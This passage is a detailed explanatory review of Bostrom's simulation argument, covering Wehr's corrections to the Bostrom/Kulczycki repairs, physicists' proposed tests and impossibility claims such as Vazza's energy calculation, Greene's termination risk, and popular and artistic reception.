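The appendix doesn't match the main text, however. In an unpublished draft, *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, Wehr (2017) reports finding several errors while trying to formalise the argument in predicate logic. In the main text, Bostrom and Kulczycki say that the appendix assumes a difference of at most a factor of one million. The appendix actually assumes a factor of at most N/1,000,000, which equals one million only if N is a trillion. If N is 9,900, the smallest value the appendix allows, non-simulators must have on average less than a hundredth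 of the population of simulators. That is a strong assumption, although the main text calls it "very weak".

Wehr proves how large N has to be if R may really be as high as a million. The bound comes from the worst case in which the first two propositions only just fail. For each simulator, there can be 99 posthuman civilisations that are not simulators, and for each of these 100 posthuman civilisations there can be 99 that never become posthuman. That makes 99 + 9,900 = 9,999 non-simulators, each with R times the simulator's population. For simulated people to outnumber unsimulated people by more than 99 to 1,

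N > 99 × (9,999R + 1).

If R is a million, N must exceed 989,901,000,099, or about 0.99 trillion. Wehr also proves that no lower bound would do.

Bostrom and Kulczycki call N a "significant number" of simulations and R an "astronomically large factor". With their 99% thresholds, the "significant number" must be nearly a million times the "astronomically large factor". According to Wehr, the argument seems more impressive than it is because readers will naturally take "significant number" to mean something much smaller.

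The criticism of the wording is fair, but most of the gap does not come from the 2003 error. Even if R is 1, so that all populations are equal on average, N must exceed 990,000. The original formula gives the same figure if 1% of civilisations become posthuman, 1% of those run simulations and f_sim is to reach 99%. The figure is this high because all three thresholds are set at 99%. A trillion simulations would also be feasible on Bostrom's estimate of computing power. A single planet-sized computer could run them in at most twelve days if each takes less than a millionth of its power for one second, or in about half a year if each takes fifteen millionths.

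The greater difficulty is that the repair makes the second proposition easier to satisfy. Once "a significant number" means a trillion, the proposition is that almost no posthuman civilisations run a trillion ancestor simulations, which would be true even if every one of them ran a billion. The repair is valid, but a reader who finds it obvious that some posthumans would want to run simulations has less reason than before to reject the second proposition.

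### Counting only people at our place in history

Bostrom and Kulczycki's other repair avoids comparing whole populations. You may not know whether your world is simulated, but you know roughly where you are in its history. For example, you know that about 100 billion people have been born and that the industrial revolution happened a couple of centuries ago. If a civilisation lasts 100 million years, nearly all of its people live at other stages, and they are irrelevant to whether somebody at your stage is simulated.

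Bostrom and Kulczycki make this precise with a "computer age birth rank", which orders people by how close their birth is to the date when somebody builds the first processor that can run at one megahertz, or a million clock cycles per second. The person born closest to that date has rank 1, the next closest has rank 2, and so on. If your rank is one billion, a civilisation contains at most one person with your rank, however long it lasts, and so does each simulation of its history.

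If both civilisations invented such a processor, the universe with two civilisations and 1,000 simulations has only 1,002 people to consider: one in the civilisation that died out, one in the civilisation that became posthuman, and 1,000 in simulations. The fraction who are simulated is 1,000/1,002, exactly what the 2003 formula gave. The formula is therefore right about people in your position, although it was wrong about people in general. The rest of the 10¹⁶ people make no difference, because you already know from your rank that you aren't one of them.

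The fact about yourself that you use to pick out these people has to meet three conditions:

1. A substantial fraction of the histories that lead to large numbers of simulations contain somebody of whom it is true.
2. Among histories that contain such people, those that don't lead to simulations don't have vastly more of them on average.
3. You know nothing else that shows you are not simulated.

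The birth rank meets the first condition if civilisations that run simulations nearly always invent a fast processor first and have at least a billion births before becoming posthuman. It meets the second automatically. Bostrom and Kulczycki call anything that would violate the third condition a defeater. A defeater consists of a more specific fact about you and empirical grounds for thinking that most people it is true of are unsimulated.

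Bostrom and Kulczycki imagine that we had reason to think every civilisation that ever runs ancestor simulations does so within a year of building its first one-megahertz processor, and shuts down any simulation whose inhabitants haven't run their own within a few simulated years of building theirs. We built such a processor decades ago and still can't run ancestor simulations, so we would have evidence that we are not in one. Bostrom and Kulczycki know of no actual evidence of this kind. Weatherson's worry about which class of people to count also applies here, because the answer depends on which facts about yourself you use.

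Thomas explains why you can't settle the matter by using all your evidence. Counting only people who share all of it leaves out nothing relevant, but even a vast number of simulations might contain few such people or none. A birth rank is specific enough to exclude the long ages of a stagnant civilisation, yet general enough that a simulation of nearly any technological history would contain somebody who has it. It also works for simulations that cover only part of history, as long as they include the right generation.

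Wehr raises two objections to this repair. One is that the first condition considers only the histories that lead to simulations, when it should compare them with the others. This is correct, but the effect is limited if no history contains more than one person with the chosen rank. If a tenth of the simulators' histories contain such a person, the fraction for non-simulators can be at most ten times higher, so N needs to be at most about ten times larger.

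The other, more fundamental objection is that ancestor simulations replay the histories of civilisations that survived to run them, so evidence that our civilisation is likely to destroy itself is also evidence that we are not in a simulation. Wehr would therefore consider, along with our birth rank, facts such as that we live on a single planet and that several nations have thermonuclear arsenals. If such facts hold in half of the non-simulators' histories but in only 1% of the simulators', people in our position are 50 times as common among the non-simulators. Counting only these people raises the ratio R from 1 to 50 and the required N from 990,000 to about 49.5 million.

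Bostrom and Kulczycki's condition about defeaters covers evidence strong enough to show that most people like us are unsimulated. Wehr is right that weaker evidence matters too, but only extremely strong evidence would outweigh the numbers Bostrom expects. The 2011 paper's definition of an ancestor simulation also includes variations on a civilisation's actual history. Survivors curious about nuclear war might simulate dangerous versions of their past more often than safe ones, and our nuclear arsenals would then be much weaker evidence that we are unsimulated.

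This repair needs far fewer simulations than the other. Wehr reports that one of the authors privately suggested R could be set to 1 here, which would require just under a million simulations instead of the trillion. The repair also fits the indifference principle better, because your place in history can be evidence about whether you are simulated.

### The doomsday argument and infinite worlds

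Bostrom and Kulczycki mention a third possible repair in a note but decline to use it, because it depends on the doomsday argument, which is much more controversial than their own. According to the doomsday argument, we should doubt that vastly more people will live after us, because our place near the beginning would then be very untypical. If "people" includes posthumans, this directly supports the first proposition. If not, it supports the claim that few histories have vastly more people before the posthuman stage than ours has had so far, which is nearly what the population assumption requires. Bostrom writes on the simulation argument website that Peter Lewis later compared the doomsday and simulation arguments and concluded that the first fails while the second succeeds.

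Both repairs also assume that the number of people is finite. In an infinite universe there may be infinitely many simulated people and infinitely many unsimulated ones, so the fraction who are simulated is undefined. You could list everyone so that the two kinds alternate, which would suggest that half are simulated, or so that 99 simulated people come before each unsimulated one, which would suggest 99%. Neither list would leave anyone out.

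In his FAQ, Bostrom proposes using densities instead. He would draw a hypersphere (the four-dimensional equivalent of a sphere) around a point in spacetime, find what fraction of the observations inside it are of a given kind, and let the radius grow without limit. If the fraction approaches a fixed value, that value measures how typical such observations are. If we may be simulated, the hypersphere should be centered on the computer that ultimately runs our simulation and should expand at the bottom level of reality, where that computer is.

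This gives a definite answer in a universe that is much the same everywhere on large scales. In other universes the limit may depend on the starting point, or may not exist, since the fraction could keep rising and falling as the sphere takes in ever larger regions with and without simulations. Bostrom argues that we need a measure of this sort anyway. If the universe is so big that every possible human observation occurs somewhere, we can't test a scientific theory by asking whether anyone observes a certain result, only by asking how typical the result is. Thomas likewise assumes a finite number of people in the relevant class, and considers infinite populations a serious problem for all reasoning from frequencies. An objection from infinity therefore threatens much more than the simulation argument, but Bostrom only sketches an answer to it.

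### The argument with exact premises

Wehr's corrected theorem turns the extra assumption into a fourth possibility. Whenever N exceeds the bound, at least one of four things is true: almost no civilisations become posthuman, almost no posthuman civilisations run N simulations, almost everyone in our position is simulated, or people in our position are more than R times as common, on average, in non-simulating civilisations as in simulating ones. No choice of thresholds makes every unwelcome possibility unlikely at once, because a larger R makes the fourth less likely but also requires a larger N, which makes it easier for the second to be true.

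To keep N small, Wehr recommends asking for less. Suppose that simulators are a majority of posthuman civilisations, that people in our position are no more common among non-simulators, and that we ask only whether most people in our position are simulated. Then 200 simulations per simulator are enough. For each simulator there is less than one posthuman non-simulator, so at most about two posthuman civilisations. Unless at least 99% of civilisations fail to become posthuman, these two come with fewer than 198 others. The total is fewer than 200 unsimulated populations for every 200 simulated ones. (Wehr's plain-English version of this result states the condition about people in our position the wrong way round, but the theorem has it right.)

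Wehr doubts that simulators would be a majority even at this level, because rich posthumans would gain too little from developing such a complex program, and because most people would think it deeply wrong to recreate the tortures of human history. Both reasons are guesses about what posthumans will want, and Bostrom considered similar ones in 2003. Wehr adds that energy is the main resource needed to run many simulations, but that the main resource needed to run even one is the effort of the intelligent agents who develop it.

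One part of the simulation argument needs no assumption about how civilisations differ in size. If a civilisation runs N complete simulations of its own past, there are N simulated people for every unsimulated person in its history. H does cancel here, because each simulation has the same population as the history it copies. Among people whose original civilisation runs at least N simulations, the fraction who are simulated is therefore at least N/(N + 1). Wehr considers the use of this inequality the main novelty of Bostrom's argument. If N is 1,000 and we accept the indifference principle, our credence that we are both unsimulated and in a civilisation that will run N such simulations should be at most 1/1,001.

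The remaining credence must go to our being simulated, to our civilisation never becoming posthuman, or to its becoming posthuman but running fewer than a thousand simulations. The inequality doesn't determine the split, so each could receive a third. Bostrom's disjunction is stronger because it requires at least one of three fractions to be close to 0 or 1. To establish it, he has to compare civilisations that run simulations with those that don't, which requires one of the two repairs.

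## What did physicists, public figures and artists make of the argument?

Physicists have asked whether a computer could produce the world we observe, and whether its inhabitants could tell that it was simulated, while philosophers have argued mostly about the indifference principle and the populations in Bostrom's formula. The physicists' work concerns the simulation hypothesis and bears only indirectly on Bostrom's three-way argument.

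### A grid in the cosmic rays

In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) drew on methods from their own field. To calculate the effects of the strong nuclear force, physicists replace continuous space and time with a lattice, a grid of points, in a box a few femtometres wide (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres). The boxes are growing and the grids are getting finer, and the three physicists extrapolated this trend to boxes the size of a cell and then a person. They then supposed that somebody had simulated our universe in the same way, on a cubic grid and with the method that needs the least computation, and worked out what we would see.

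On a grid, a particle moving along an axis has a slightly different relation between energy and momentum from one moving diagonally, and the difference grows with its energy. The grid also sets a maximum energy, which is higher the finer the spacing. Cosmic rays are the most energetic particles we observe, so they are the best place to look for these effects. Physicists expect them to become rare above a certain energy anyway, called the Greisen–Zatsepin–Kuzmin (GZK) cutoff, because very energetic protons lose energy in collisions with the microwave radiation left over from the early universe. Observers do see a decline near this cutoff. The grid's maximum energy can't be lower than the limit we observe, so Beane and colleagues concluded that the grid spacing is at most about 10⁻¹² femtometres, which corresponds to an energy of 10¹¹ GeV. They place the cutoff at 6 × 10²⁰ electronvolts, about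 ten times the standard value, but their bound is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

If the grid causes the decline, the arrival directions of the most energetic cosmic rays should show the symmetry of a cube. A much finer grid would escape detection because the microwave radiation removes the particles that would reveal it, so the test works only for a grid close to the present bound. A positive result would be evidence that space is a grid, which could be true even if no computer were simulating it. Beane and colleagues also point out that other theories treat directions in space as not equivalent.

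They doubt that any but the earliest simulations would be so crude, since physicists already correct for the distortions that a grid causes. Bostrom makes the same point in his FAQ and adds that a uniform grid across the whole observable universe would waste an enormous amount of computing power. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of technology beyond Earth, still includes a GZK cutoff that varies with direction as something to look for.

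Some popular writers claim that the world is grainy and treat this as evidence that we live in a simulation. An article in The Conversation describes our world as "pixelated" and counts the speed of light as another hint, because a virtual world would also have a maximum speed. In standard quantum mechanics, an atom has discrete energy levels, but space and time aren't divided into smallest units. An unsimulated universe could also have a speed limit, so the limit favours the simulation hypothesis only if there is some reason to expect it more in a simulation.

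### Two supposed proofs of impossibility

Ringel and Kovrizhin (2017), in *Quantized gravitational responses and the sign problem*, studied quantum Monte Carlo, a numerical method that represents a quantum system as a weighted sum over many configurations and samples them at random in proportion to their weights. This works if no weight is negative, because the weights can then serve as probabilities. If some are negative or complex, they largely cancel and the method becomes impractically slow, which physicists call the sign problem.

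Ringel and Kovrizhin showed that in certain systems no local change of description removes the sign problem. Their main example is a form of the fractional quantum Hall effect in which waves travel along each edge of the material in one direction only. If all the weights were real and non-negative, every wave on an edge would need a mirror-image wave running the other way along the same edge. No such wave exists, so some of the weights must be negative or complex.

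The result rules out one family of methods, and Ringel and Kovrizhin explicitly set non-local methods aside. The main text of their preprint never mentions the simulation hypothesis, but some media reported the result as proof that we don't live in a simulation. Bostrom replies that simulators could use quantum computers, or could produce the appearance of such a material without computing its physics. Eliott Edge and Chad Ashton Brown, who defend the hypothesis in *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, also misreport the result. They credit Ringel and Kovrizhin with proving that the memory needed to simulate a few hundred electrons would take more atoms than the observable universe has, but the preprint contains no such calculation.

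In *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses a similar dispute, over whether the difficulty of putting certain particles on a lattice shows that the universe isn't a computer. Researchers have found ways around that difficulty, some of which add an extra dimension to space. Aaronson warns against calling part of physics "noncomputable" just because the first method for simulating it failed.

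Faizal, Krauss, Shabir and colleagues (2025) made a bolder claim in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*. They start from Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They argue that an algorithmic theory of physics would have the same limit, and they add a "non-algorithmic" layer to settle the truths it can't prove. Because a computer can't reproduce this layer, they conclude that the simulation hypothesis is logically impossible.

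*Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies that a limit on what we can prove about a system doesn't limit what a computer can run. The universe would be beyond computers only if it had to solve an undecidable problem to get from one state to the next, and nobody has found a physical process that does. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, a grid of cells live or die by simple rules. No algorithm can tell for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out, yet any laptop can run the game step by step. This reply seems decisive against the argument by Faizal and colleagues as it stands, because they assume that physical reality contains the non-algorithmic layer, which is what they needed to show.

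David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute took a more careful approach in the *Journal of Physics: Complexity*, where he mathematically defined what it means for one universe to simulate another. He proved that, if computers can simulate physics, a universe could contain a computer that simulates that same universe. One blogger reposted an announcement of this work under the title *Debunking Simulation Hypothesis* (2025), but the work does not refute the hypothesis.

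### Vazza's calculation

The most detailed case that nobody could run the simulation rests on energy. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, combines two results. The Bekenstein bound limits the information in a sphere of radius R that contains energy E to

I = 2πER / (ħc ln 2) bits,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c the speed of light. And erasing one bit costs at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature of the computer. Vazza sets T at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the microwave background, and considers three simulations.

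| What the computer simulates | Finest detail (cm) | Information (bits) | Energy to encode it (erg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 8.9 × 10¹⁰⁸ |
| Earth, full resolution | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁵⁹ |
| Earth, low resolution | 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10³⁵ |

The visible universe contains about 2.7 × 10⁷⁸ erg, which is too little by a factor of more than 10³⁰. To simulate the Earth at full resolution, the simulators would have to convert roughly an entire star cluster into energy, and use about as much again at every time step.

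Simulating the low-resolution Earth takes only as much energy as the Sun radiates in two minutes. Vazza bases the resolution on neutrinos that cross the planet and are detected by the IceCube observatory at the South Pole, with energies of up to about 10¹⁷ electronvolts. He takes their wavelength as the coarsest detail that would agree with the data. The obstacle is time, because light crosses one wavelength in 4.1 × 10⁻³² seconds, so each simulated second takes more than 10³¹ steps. Even a black hole used as a computer, the fastest that physics seems to allow, would perform only between 8 × 10¹⁵ and 5.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per bit per second. One simulated second would then take between 1.3 million and about 100 million years. (Vazza's paper gives 14 million for the lower figure, but his 4.2 × 10¹³ seconds come to 1.3 million years.) People inside the simulation wouldn't notice the delay,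 but even at the faster rate, a computer that started at the Big Bang would by now have simulated about three hours.

The table gives the maximum number of bits each region could hold, but a simulator might not need to store that many. Earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so the full-resolution figure allows about 10²⁵ bits per atom. Vazza concedes that a description could be shorter, but thinks it implausible that it would be shorter by several orders of magnitude.

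### Must a simulation contain the physics?

Bostrom replies that Vazza misses the point, because a simulation need only convince its inhabitants. He had written in 2003 that simulating the entire universe down to the quantum level is "obviously infeasible". He adds in the FAQ that even if complete simulations were possible, simulators could run vastly more partial ones with the same resources, so we would more probably be in a partial one.

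Vazza estimates that simulating a single second of a low-resolution Earth would take about 4 × 10⁸² operations, while Bostrom's figures give at most about 10³⁷ for the entire mental history of humankind. In *Simulation Inferences*, Gwern relies on the same work as Vazza, by the physicist Seth Lloyd, on the limits of computers. But he concludes that physics permits simulated worlds, because he uses Bostrom's estimate of the computation required.

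Vazza weakens the case for his neutrino limit in a footnote about the full-resolution Earth, where he grants that the simulator could feed astrophysicists fake data with "modest" extra resources. Astrophysicists also study data from the IceCube neutrino detector, so a simulator who can fake what a telescope records can presumably fake the detector's flashes of light without tracking neutrinos through the planet.

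Vazza makes a better argument in his conclusion. He grants that physics can't rule out a simulation of one person's brain, but argues that many people who share a world need a consistent one, and that their experiments would soon force the simulator to model Earth in fine detail. In a commentary in the same journal, Edge and Brown (2026) object that he merely asserts that the simulator would need this much detail. They think it needs consistency only where somebody looks. A preprint that borrows Vazza's title, *Astrophysical Constraints on the Simulation Hypothesis for This Universe*, draws on biology and also proposes a simulation that computes events only when observers require them.

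The objection is fair, but nobody has calculated how much computation such consistency would require. Bostrom's 2003 paper already makes an exception for devices, such as computers, that use unobserved microscopic processes to give results we can check. A simulator has to make them give the right answers. Edge and Brown also cite research that puts the throughput of human perception and behaviour at about 10 bits per second. That figure measures what people take in and act on, so it doesn't lower Bostrom's far higher estimate, which is for the brain processes he thinks produce experience.

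Vazza answered the commentary in an April 2026 post. He stood by his paper, described the dispute as a clash of scholarly cultures, and said he had tested the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test.

Bostrom denies that his reply makes the hypothesis untestable. Simulators could open a window in front of you with a message saying that you live in a simulation. More realistically, evidence about whether civilisations survive their own technology bears on the hypothesis.

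Physics experiments can also count as evidence, but only slightly. Someone might give the hypothesis a credence of 20% and expect a cubic pattern in the cosmic rays of one simulated universe in a thousand, and of no unsimulated universe. If a thorough search finds no pattern, their credence should fall to 0.1998/0.9998, or 19.98%. The better simulators are at faking, the less we can learn from an experiment. Bostrom's reply protects the hypothesis from refutation by physics, but it also makes most physical evidence irrelevant to it.

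Bostrom's argument is more vulnerable to this objection than the simulation hypothesis, because it needs a premise about what computers can do. But even if Vazza were right about every genuine simulation, one of the three propositions would still be true, because no civilisation in a universe like ours would run ancestor simulations and N in Bostrom's formula would be zero. There would, however, be no reason left to take the third proposition seriously. A universe with other physical constants might still simulate ours, and Vazza found suitable combinations when he varied six constants at random across a million imaginary universes. The simulation argument gives no reason to believe in such universes, because it starts from civilisations like ours and the physics we observe.

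### The danger of finding out

The philosopher Preston Greene argued in "The Termination Risks of Simulation Science" (2020) that we shouldn't run experiments to find out whether we live in a simulation. Simulators may want to learn how unsimulated civilisations develop. If we found experimental evidence that we are simulated, our history would depart from that of an unsimulated civilisation, the simulation would lose its value, and the simulators might shut it down. Philosophical arguments carry no such risk, since unsimulated people can follow the same reasoning.

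Bostrom agrees that we should probably not run a test that would settle whether we live in a simulation, though he doubts that anyone can design one. The danger Greene describes arises only if the simulators are careless enough to leave a trace and would end the world because we found it. Bostrom supposes that simulators can edit memories or restart the simulation from an earlier point, which would give them milder remedies.

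Greene also warned that running ancestor simulations could get us shut down, and in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* Harris uses this warning to defend the second proposition. If simulated people keep running simulations of their own, one of these, which Harris calls "back-breaking", must eventually overload the computers at the bottom. A civilisation that may itself be simulated can't tell how close that point is. Harris thinks civilisations would heed this danger more readily than we heed warnings about climate change or nuclear weapons, because each can protect itself by abstaining, without needing others to cooperate.

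Bostrom replied that abstention would have to be nearly universal. He also thinks simulators could stop their simulated civilisations from using too much computing power without killing anybody, so a civilisation that expected this would have much less to fear. Greene noticed that the more willing we are to run simulations, the more probable it is that others like us have done so and that we are in one, which makes running them riskier. If we decide against it, the risk recedes and running them becomes attractive again. This makes it hard to predict that cautious civilisations will all settle on abstaining.

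In "AI Creation and the Cosmic Host" (2024), Bostrom suggests that simulators and other powerful beings may have norms, and that we may have moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that respects those norms. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) uses the simulation hypothesis more directly, proposing it as a worldview for AI systems in which a creator runs our world to gain experience from human lives.

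### From "one of three" to "we live in a simulation"

Popular accounts of the argument dropped two of its three propositions early on. Bostrom's own 2003 newspaper article had a subtitle about the high probability of living in a Matrix. In the *New York Times* in 2007, John Tierney told readers that, on a fairly reasonable assumption, it is almost a mathematical certainty that we live in somebody else's simulation. That assumption amounts to denying the other two propositions.

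In April 2016 the American Museum of Natural History in New York devoted its annual Isaac Asimov debate to whether the universe is a simulation. The panel included Zohreh Davoudi, one of the physicists who proposed the cosmic-ray test. Scientific American's *Stop Asking If the Universe Is a Computer Simulation* calls the debate pivotal in bringing the idea into pop culture, though the *Matrix* films and Tierney's column had appeared long before.

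Elon Musk gave the best-known odds that June, at the Code Conference in California. He argued that video games had gone from *Pong* to realistic worlds in forty years and would become indistinguishable from reality. Since billions of devices would run them, he put the chance that we are in "base reality" at one in billions. He added that the alternative was for civilisation to end, which is one of the possibilities in Bostrom's argument, but he left out the possibility that advanced civilisations don't care to run such simulations. He also didn't ask whether characters in a game would be conscious. Bostrom's website nevertheless lists Musk's explanation among its popular introductions.

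Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?* put the chances at "about 50–50" in its headline. The figure comes from the astronomer David Kipping, who combined Bostrom's first two propositions into one, that nobody runs ancestor simulations, and gave it an initial probability of one half. Bostrom had given his three propositions roughly equal probabilities, so Kipping's regrouping raised the probability that we live in a simulation from about a third to almost a half without any new evidence.

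The podcaster Joe Rogan interviewed Bostrom on 12 September 2019. They spent much of the second half of the conversation on what became known as Rogan's "fourth option", that perhaps we live before anyone has built a simulation. Bostrom's answer relies on the indifference principle. Rogan had run into much the same difficulty as the forum critic whose objection Ben Garfinkel thought valid against the 2003 paper. He misjudged the logic of the disjunction, but he argued about the disjunction itself, which few other public figures did.

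Artists have mostly used the third proposition. Bostrom records that Jay Scheib's play *World of Wires*, which opened in New York in January 2012, drew on the simulation argument. The play also drew on Rainer Werner Fassbinder's 1973 film *Welt am Draht*, which was based on Daniel Galouye's 1963 novel about a man who works on a simulated world and discovers that his own is simulated too. The novel predates Bostrom's paper by forty years, and its plot assumes from the start that the third proposition is true. In a 2018 episode of the television series *Atlanta*, Darius explains Bostrom's idea to a party guest who is high on cannabis, and she is alarmed by the thought that nothing is real. Bostrom sees no benefit in describing the idea that way, since a simulated world would still be part of reality.

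In Hervé Le Tellier's novel *L'Anomalie*, which won the Prix Goncourt in 2020, a passenger plane lands in New York in March, and the same plane with the same people aboard appears again in June. Scientists weigh several explanations, including one they name after Bostrom, that the world is a simulation. They infer a simulation from a glitch, whereas Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on glitches. He is very sceptical of people who report them, because he expects ordinary human error to produce such reports whether or not we are simulated.

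Recent coverage gives only a short version of the argument. In *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, Al-Sibai (2025) summarises the 2003 paper as proposing that we may all be living in a computer simulation. In the Polish article *Czy żyjemy w symulacji?* (2026), published by Spider's Web in September, the astronomer Catherine Heymans explained why anyone would want to simulate us. A month later, in the title of *Our universe is not just a computer simulation* (2026), The Skeptic blamed Big Tech billionaires for the belief that we live in a simulation.

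An explanation from Georgia Tech (2026) is more faithful because it starts from the supposition that humanity will become able to run simulations and will run many of them. But it attributes to Bostrom the suggestion that a simulation that seems just like you from the outside would also feel like you on the inside. He deliberately assumed less, leaving open whether a convincing imitation would feel anything.
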